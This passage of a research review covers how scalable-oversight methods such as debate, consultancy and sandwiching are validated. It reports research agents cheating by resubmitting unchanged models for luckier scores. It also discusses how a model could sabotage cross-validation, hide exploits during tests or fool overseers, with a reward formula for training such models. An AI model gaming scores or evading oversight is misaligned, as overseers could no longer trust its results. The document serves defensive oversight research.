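½·[2bp/(b + p) + 2(1 − b)(1 − p)/(2 − b − p)]

In the larger Qwen pairing on code, the share of correct solutions, b, was 0.737. The judge accepted 79.0% of solutions with debate and 86.4% with consultancy. Judges accepting solutions at random at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the different acceptance rates account for about 1 point of debate's 14-point lead.

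They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. A judge that guesses scores 0 on average, however often it says yes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions, equals (1 + J)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in points:

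| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | mathematics | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | mathematics | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
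| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

The first five gains remain significant by both accuracy and balanced accuracy, and the last three are significant by neither. The objection therefore doesn't change the team's conclusion about where debate helps. Debate still does better by plain accuracy, so the change of metric also can't explain why the results went from mostly negative in February to positive in May.

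The sizes of the gains were less consistent across metrics. The larger Qwen pairing's gain on mathematics was the second largest by macro-F1 but only 2.5 points by accuracy. This can happen when a judge that rejects almost nothing starts rejecting slightly more. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. One judge accepts all 75 and rejects only 2 of the 25 wrong ones. Another rejects 8 wrong ones but also 4 correct ones. The second judge's accuracy is only 2 points higher (79% against 77%), but its balanced accuracy is 9 points higher and its macro-F1 is 14 points higher.

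If the verdict serves as a training reward, J is probably the most informative of these measures. It equals p_true − p_false, the solver's advantage from giving a correct solution rather than an incorrect one when the reward is a yes or no. It measures this incentive imperfectly because the correct and incorrect solutions here mostly answer different questions, some of which the judge may find harder than others.

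### Datasets left out

Elasky and colleagues report dropping BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because too many answers were mislabelled. They also dropped ZebraLogic, ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves and HumanEval+ because their models already solved nearly every problem that had a reliable label.

Both are good reasons for leaving out a dataset, but the second favours debate, because debate helped in these experiments mainly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. If a critic leads the judge to reject an extra 30% of wrong solutions and changes nothing else, accuracy rises by 12 points when 40% of the solutions are wrong, but by only 1.5 points when 5% are. The published gains therefore apply to questions that the proposer often gets wrong, and a team that used debate on all of its work would see a smaller average benefit.

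BigCodeBench is harder to assess. In February, Elasky and Nakasako used a partly repaired version of this set of programming tasks. When two debaters each defended their own program, the judge accepted 90% of incorrect programs, compared with 39% in the matching form of consultancy. They attributed this to the judge's credulity, because two confident debaters who are both wrong give the impression that one of them must be right. In May, Elasky and colleagues instead blamed ambiguous task descriptions and faulty tests.

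A faulty test can make a good judge look bad. One task was to write a program that returns a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, and both debaters' programs returned ten values. The judge accepted them, but the test required nine, so the experiment recorded a judging error.

Such faults were common. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks and independently found nine of ten bugs that users had reported. But the same faults affected consultancy, so they explain the gap between 90% and 39% only if debate makes their effect worse. Elasky and colleagues argue that it does, because a critic can win by pointing to a test that fails for a bad reason. That could lead a judge to reject good programs, but it is less clear why a judge would accept so many programs that fail their tests.

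Researchers also have more reason to look for faulty labels after a disappointing result than after a good one. The team started the repair from debate transcripts and treated disagreement between well-reasoned debaters as a sign that a task was faulty, so the repair may have removed some tasks because debate worked badly on them. The team limited this risk by checking every proposed test against a known correct program, and none of the main results from May uses the repaired dataset.

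### Questions the model usually fails

Arcadia Alignment chose the questions for its best-of-N study by how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 could solve them. It kept those the model solved in 5 to 60% of eight attempts, which means one to four times. If the solutions to a question are all right or all wrong, selecting among them can't change the accuracy. The debaters' text cost about $500 per question, so the team could afford only 28 questions and had good reason to avoid uninformative ones.

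Leaving such questions out makes the average effect look larger than it would be on a whole benchmark. For example, if 40% of the questions have both right and wrong solutions and a protocol gains 20 points on those, its overall gain is 8 points. The 60% upper limit could also have favoured debate over the judge alone, because it excludes questions that the model usually gets right. On those questions, a critic has more correct solutions to attack and fewer wrong ones to expose.

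The team checked this with 30 questions chosen at random from those the model had solved at least once, but not every time, in 50 attempts. The general pattern was the same, and rebuttals helped even more on the grid puzzles. So the upper limit doesn't seem to explain the main results, although 30 questions across three kinds of task may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

The second sample still left out questions the model never solves. On these questions, the accuracy of the selected solution is zero whatever the judge does. But they matter a lot if people rely on the verdict, because the judge then has to reject every solution. In Elasky and Nakasako's February experiment on programming tasks, judges were right only 11% of the time with debate when both debaters had the wrong answer, compared with 62% with consultancy.

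## Validation on unseen datasets, domains and judges

New questions from the same dataset can expose a lucky result, but a method that exploits quirks of the dataset or the judge will do just as well on them. A team can catch more of these failures by also testing on new datasets, domains and judges. The order of the tests matters, because a test provides much less evidence once the team has revised its method in response to the result.

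### A validation procedure

A careful team would take these steps:

1. It gives its method and the baseline equal tuning budgets. If debate gets forty revisions of its prompts, consultancy gets forty as well, with the same computing power and staff time. This catches leads that come from unequal effort.
2. It logs every variant it tries, including the abandoned ones, with their scores. Readers can then work out how large a gain luck alone could have produced from that many variants on a test of that size.
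3. It freezes the protocol, including the prompts, the number of turns, the metric, the rules for leaving out questions or participants, and the gain that would count as a success. This catches changes of metric and exclusions that the team might otherwise justify after seeing the results.
4. It tests the frozen method and the baseline once, on new questions, new datasets, new domains and held-out judges.

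Each part of the final test can expose a different failure:

| What is new | Failure it can expose | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions from the same source | Variants that won by luck | The best of 50 useless prompts falls back to the baseline |
| Datasets | Tricks that depend on how someone built the data | Choosing the most common answer fails when each problem has only one attempted solution |
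| Domains | Dependence on one kind of gap or error | Verified quotations settle a question about a story but not one about a proof |
| Judges | Patches for one judge's mistakes, and tricks that exploit them | A word limit helps only with judges that favour long text |

It helps to change the dataset, domain and judge one at a time before changing them all together. Wen and colleagues changed several things at once when they ran their trial on Claude Sonnet 4, so the trial's failure was hard to explain.

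New test data is useful only if it lacks the pattern that the method exploits, and the out-of-distribution maths and code tests in the same study still contained it. Before the final test, a team can list the patterns its method might rely on and, for each one, look for a dataset that lacks it. Choosing judges requires similar care. Different models often accept the same wrong answers, so an answer key, where one exists, is a safer check than a second model.

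If the method fails and the team revises it, the test material becomes part of the development set and the next attempt needs new material. A reusable holdout lets a team run more tests on a large set of questions, but it doesn't help much when the team has only three spare domains. The team should therefore start with tests whose material is easy to replace, such as new questions from the dataset the method was developed on, and use up a spare domain only if the method passes them.

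### Counting domains instead of questions

Suppose a team tests its frozen protocol on three unseen domains. The protocol beats the baseline by 6 points on the first and 1 on the second, and trails it by 2 on the third. The average gain is 1.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the standard error of the average is 4.0/√3, or 2.3. With only three figures, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, or about 10 points, so the interval for the true average gain across domains of this kind runs from about −8 to +12.

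This calculation uses only the three gains, so the interval would be just as wide if each domain had a million questions. A team that took 10,000 questions from each domain and treated them as 30,000 questions from one source would get an interval of about ±0.6 points, assuming accuracies near 60% and a correlation of 0.5 between the method's and the baseline's errors. The team would conclude that the protocol works, which is true for the average of these three domains, but it presumably wants to use the protocol in other domains.

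Testing more domains does help. If the standard deviation stays at 4.0, the uncertainty in points is:

| Domains tested | Average gain over all such domains | Gain on one further domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ±10.0 | ±20.1 |
| 5 | ±5.0 | ±12.3 |
| 10 | ±2.9 | ±9.6 |
| 25 | ±1.7 | ±8.5 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for a team with one particular use in mind, such as checking alignment research. Its values improve little after ten domains, because by then most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between domains. Choosing domains that resemble the target would reduce those differences.

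Both columns assume that the tested domains are a random sample of the relevant ones and that gains are roughly normally distributed. Researchers can only test domains where someone knows the answers, and those are probably easier to judge than the rest, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The same arithmetic applies to judges. In Elasky and colleagues' main comparison, five pairings of debater and judge gained an average of 9.0 points from debate. Three of the five gains are significant on their own, but the interval for the average (±9.6) includes zero.

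### Automated researchers as a test case

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported a large experiment that used several of these safeguards. The study also appeared, with more cautious wording, as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

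The agents were not designing oversight protocols, and existing benchmarks could measure all of these failures. The study is still a good test of validation because it shows how well heavily tuned methods perform on measures that were not used to tune them.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method got the same training budget of about 30 minutes on one GPU. Agents had to describe each method in writing before training, and the system froze the description before they saw a score. This stops agents from inventing a rationale afterwards, but they can still use each score to design their next method.

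A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tuning benchmarks. On each benchmark it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On each benchmark, a method is scored by the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark gets zero, however well it does on the others. This makes it harder to win by exploiting a single benchmark.

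Chen and colleagues then used three further checks:

- A benchmark that the agents never saw. It had to involve the same underlying failure in different material. For power seeking and privacy violations, it was another part of a benchmark used for tuning, which makes it a weaker test.
- Audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test for up to five turns. A judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10.
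- Training a larger model with the same method. The larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters, and four of the ten came from a different model family.

They used scores on the withheld benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit. As they point out, this made the benchmark a validation set and left Petri as the test. They also report how the top-scoring method did on the withheld benchmark without this selection.

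#### Effects on tuned and withheld measures

On the tuning benchmarks, the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On the withheld benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. It also did better in the Petri audits for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains carried over to the larger models.

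For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking as well, with 100 three-turn conversations each:

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap closed on tuning benchmarks | 82% | 79% |
| Petri score, untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Petri score, method near the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Petri score, selected method | 5.7 | 2.1 |
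| Gap closed on Petri by the selected method | 28% | 86% |

(Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model processes. The last row applies the formula above to Petri's scale, where the best possible score is 1.)

The two methods closed about the same share of the gap during tuning, but the method for deception kept only a third of its apparent effect in the audit. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different scales.

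Methods in the middle of the ranking had also achieved most of the audited improvement. For deception, the selected method did no better than a mid-ranked one. Overfitting to the tuning benchmarks would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues offer other explanations. The small models may already have been near the safest behaviour they could learn, or returns may have been diminishing steadily without reaching zero. Four audited methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

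Luck can explain only part of the tuned scores. Suppose 150 methods are tested on four benchmarks of 200 examples each, where the untrained model scores 50%. If every method has a true score of 75% and their errors are independent, the best one will appear to close about 8 percentage points more of the gap than it really does. An error of that size matters for sycophancy, at 26%, but much less for deception. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

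#### How a withheld benchmark can mislead

Chen and colleagues also tried tuning on a single benchmark. For prompt injection, the resulting method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, and −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4% on three unseen ones.

The 69.4% comes from InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study withheld for prompt injection. If the researchers had checked only InjecAgent, this narrow method would have seemed to generalise almost perfectly, because the single dataset they withheld happened to be a favourable one.

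A larger trial on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Each of three teams of eight agents tuned on a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three unseen benchmarks, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning on several benchmarks at once seems to have been important for the main result.

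#### Costs, comparisons and gaps in the testing

The study rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but its check would usually miss a loss smaller than 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance, even though several runs shared a starting model.

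The comparison between agents and people broke the rule of equal budgets. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, allowed up to eight hours for each, and didn't let them revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents tried about 150 scored methods per failure. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but these figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' lead over the best human idea was only 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct.

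In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap on Petri, while the released model closed 72%. Petri scores also guided the search, so the 65% could be lower on a different audit.

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods harm abilities outside mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. Some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or new. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the main Petri audits, so these had no held-out judge. The study provides little evidence about research that nobody can score reliably, which is where scalable oversight would matter most.

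### Testing close to the target

Results vary less among similar domains, so a team could concentrate on domains very close to the one it cares about. Some alignment researchers propose doing this with the powerful model that the team actually wants to supervise. A protocol would then have to generalise from one domain to a similar one, but not from weak models to strong ones.

For example, a laboratory might want a model's help with theoretical alignment research. String theory could be a substitute because it is also abstract and difficult, and some people can check the answers. Non-specialists would supervise the model's work on string theory, and experts would then judge whether it had reproduced important results. This is sandwiching with a stronger model and a more carefully chosen subject.

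With several such subjects, the laboratory can use cross-validation:

1. It chooses, say, five subjects similar to the target in content and difficulty.
2. It sets one aside and tunes the protocol on the other four.
3. It freezes the protocol and tests it on the fifth.
4. It starts again from the original protocol with a different subject set aside, until each subject has served as the test once.

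If the laboratory kept a prompt from an earlier round, it would be testing a subject on which it had already tuned that prompt. People remember what they learned in the first round, so proper repetition may be easier with AI agents whose memory the laboratory can clear.

In the example with three domains, suppose choosing similar subjects reduced the standard deviation of the gains from 4 points to 1. The interval for the average gain would shrink from ±10 points to ±2.5, and the range for one more subject would shrink from ±20 to ±5.

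#### General methods or local ones

Testing near the target makes specialised methods more acceptable. Cotra originally asked for domain-general techniques, partly because researchers would have to rely on them with much larger models. If a laboratory can test on the model it will use and on subjects close to its own, an instruction that exploits the way mathematicians write proofs may be fine for supervising proofs. Some who favour testing near the target are more hopeful about methods that use the structure of a particular domain than about methods meant to work everywhere.

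The disagreement is about whether suitable test subjects will exist when a laboratory needs them. If they do, requiring methods to generalize rules out useful ones for little benefit. Otherwise, a record of success across very different domains may be the best evidence available.

#### Where cross-validation fails

A model could sabotage the tests if it knows which subjects have experts who can check its work. It could behave well in those subjects and mislead its supervisors in others, and every round of cross-validation would still look good. A laboratory that suspects this needs other precautions, designed for a model that may be hostile.

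A model without any such plan may still learn to predict what the labellers would say. Suppose the expert labellers make the same kind of mistake on 10% of questions in every test subject. A model that always gives the true answer scores 90% against their labels, while a model that predicts the labels scores 100%, so cross-validation favours the second model. If the experts would be wrong on 40% of questions in the target subject, that model would answer only 60% of them correctly.

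Overfitting is a greater danger when a laboratory trains a model on the test subjects than when it only uses them to choose between protocols, because training searches through far more possibilities. For the same reason, a measurement can be good enough for checking a model but not for training it. A laboratory with five independent measurements of an outcome can train on three and check with the other two. If it trains on all five, the model may learn to tamper with every one.

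Eventually, there may be no subject of similar difficulty in which people know the answers. Supporters of the approach expect this to become a serious problem once models are moderately better than the best humans. Withheld measurements may remain useful for longer, since a sensor can record what happened even if nobody understands the model's reasoning.

### Attacking the oversight method

A sandwiching experiment shows what happened in one training run, and a different run might have found a way to fool the overseer. A team can search for such failures deliberately by training a model to produce bad work that the overseer approves. The team needs a source of truth that the overseer lacks, such as an answer key or an expert. It can then use the reward

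α·(overseer's score) − (1 − α)·(true score)

where α is between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is ordinary training against the overseer. As α falls, the model gains more from doing badly by the true measure.

The team trains models at several values of α and selects those that score as well with the overseer as normally trained models do. The worst true score among them shows how bad a model can be without the overseer detecting it. Suppose the overseer approves 80 to 85% of a normal model's answers. If it also approves 82% of the answers from a hostile model that is right only 30% of the time, its approval rate can't rule out such a model.

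In many real tasks, nobody can tell directly whether the work is bad, so the team needs an indirect test of the overseer. If the team worries that a model could hide a security flaw in code, it can challenge the model to write code that the overseer approves but that deletes a particular file when run. Hiding the deletion should be about as difficult as hiding the flaw, but anyone can check whether the file is gone. The team could also train two models to win approval for contradictory answers to the same questions. If both succeed, the overseer must have approved some wrong answers, even if nobody knows which.

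*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, the word-game project, based its version of this test on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The project gave the model an extra incentive to score higher with the flawed overseer than it would with a flawless one. In the simplest protocol, with an overseer that ignored one of the four bad words, a moderate incentive cut the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's score by only 0.05. Training without the extra incentive would have left much of this weakness undetected.

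The project also replaced the trained model with a program that generated random clues and kept the one with the highest reward. This table gives the true scores without and with a strong incentive to fool the overseer:

| Protocol and overseer | Trained model | Search program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer alone, negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.16 → 1.12 |
| Consultancy, negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.16 → 1.09 |
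| Critiques, negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 3.07 → 3.07 |
| Critiques, biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 2.25 → 1.16 |

Consultancy protects a negligent overseer fairly well against the trained model but hardly at all against the search program, so a team that relied on the trained model would overestimate its protection. Critiques do well against both attackers when the overseer is negligent, but they fail against the search program when the overseer is biased.

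According to the project, the search program may have exploited noise in the software that compares words, which would make its result less relevant to other tasks. The trained models had also not finished improving. Even so, one failed attack is weak evidence that a protocol is safe.

A team can also overfit to its attackers. If it revises the protocol until a particular attack fails, it may have blocked only that attack, so it should exclude some attackers from the revision process. A misaligned model might also avoid exploiting a weakness during the test so that it can exploit it later.

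Adversarial tests don't replace sandwiching, because some methods may work by making a model more inclined to be honest without making the overseer harder to fool. An adversarial test would miss that benefit, which a sandwiching experiment could detect.

### Theory as a safeguard

A mathematical argument doesn't depend on the quirks of a dataset, and researchers can use it to work out which failures to look for. One such failure in debate is the obfuscated argument, a long chain of claims containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge where the argument fails. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 in *Debate update*, after experiments with human debaters and judges.

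*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed a protocol meant to solve this problem. In the discussion of the post, Irving wrote that the scalable oversight experiments since the original work had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem.

Experiments can easily miss a problem that arises in only a few debates. If obfuscated arguments appear in 5% of debates and lower the judge's accuracy in those debates from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. An experiment would need about 11,000 debates in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the questions are about short stories and a quotation can settle them, obfuscated arguments may never appear, and no number of debates would reveal the problem. A much smaller experiment could detect it if the questions were chosen to provoke such arguments, and Irving hopes to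 build datasets for this purpose.

In reply, Barnes asked for well-informed, well-trained human judges and a higher standard of success. Experiments should test whether the protocol gives the right answer very reliably. If the goal is only a statistically significant lead over a baseline, researchers need many debates, which pushes them towards cheap and shallow ones.

#### What the proof assumes

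Prover-estimator debate works as follows:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or correct.
4. The chosen claim becomes the new main claim, and the process repeats.
5. In each round, the judge checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true.

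The prover earns a reward by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same amount. The estimator only has to choose probabilities that give the prover no error to predict, which doesn't require finding the hidden mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that, under three conditions, the prover answers correctly with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error allowance. If ε is 0.01, that is at least 95%. Training must reach the game's equilibrium, the prover must know the answers to the claims it makes, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

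Stability excludes many ordinary arguments, because small doubts about the steps add up to a large doubt about the result. A proof with 100 necessary steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, has only a 37% chance of being right. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments.

If no suitable argument exists, the prover's expected reward falls below a known threshold. If the theory's other assumptions hold, a team could therefore use the rewards to check whether training had succeeded, without an answer key. This is useful for scalable oversight, but the method still needs a reliable judge. When a commenter asked about judges with systematic biases, Irving agreed that these could break the method.

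#### What happened in training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to play the game, using questions about the QuALITY stories. A stronger model stood in for the human judge at the end of each debate. Training rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. It penalised the estimator by (y − p)², where p is the probability it assigns to a claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. An estimator that always assigns a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25.

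They compared the theory's assumptions with what they observed:

| Assumption | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors varied widely and did not steadily decline |
| Arguments break down into stable smaller claims | The smaller claims drifted away from the main one |
| Each player learns to respond well to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero |
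| The final judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their description of this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. They acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow. The prover also changed so little that the experiment barely tested what a trained prover would do. The protocol requires giving the estimator the opposite of the prover's reward, but they trained it to give accurate probabilities. They report no scores for ordinary debate trained in the same way, so the results don't show whether the problem is this protocol or a general difficulty in training such small models to debate.

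They don't think the experiment refutes the theory, and they didn't test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments. But the experiment shows that a team can build a protocol that has a proof and end up with a system the proof doesn't cover. The assumptions need testing, and a team can measure each of the four in the table.

Guan and Hou suggest doing this in stages. A team would first check that the final judge gives consistent, correct verdicts on simple claims. It would then measure whether the prover's smaller claims follow from the main one, and train the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate on new claims. It would train the prover and estimator together only after these steps, and turn to deliberately obfuscated arguments once the joint training was stable.
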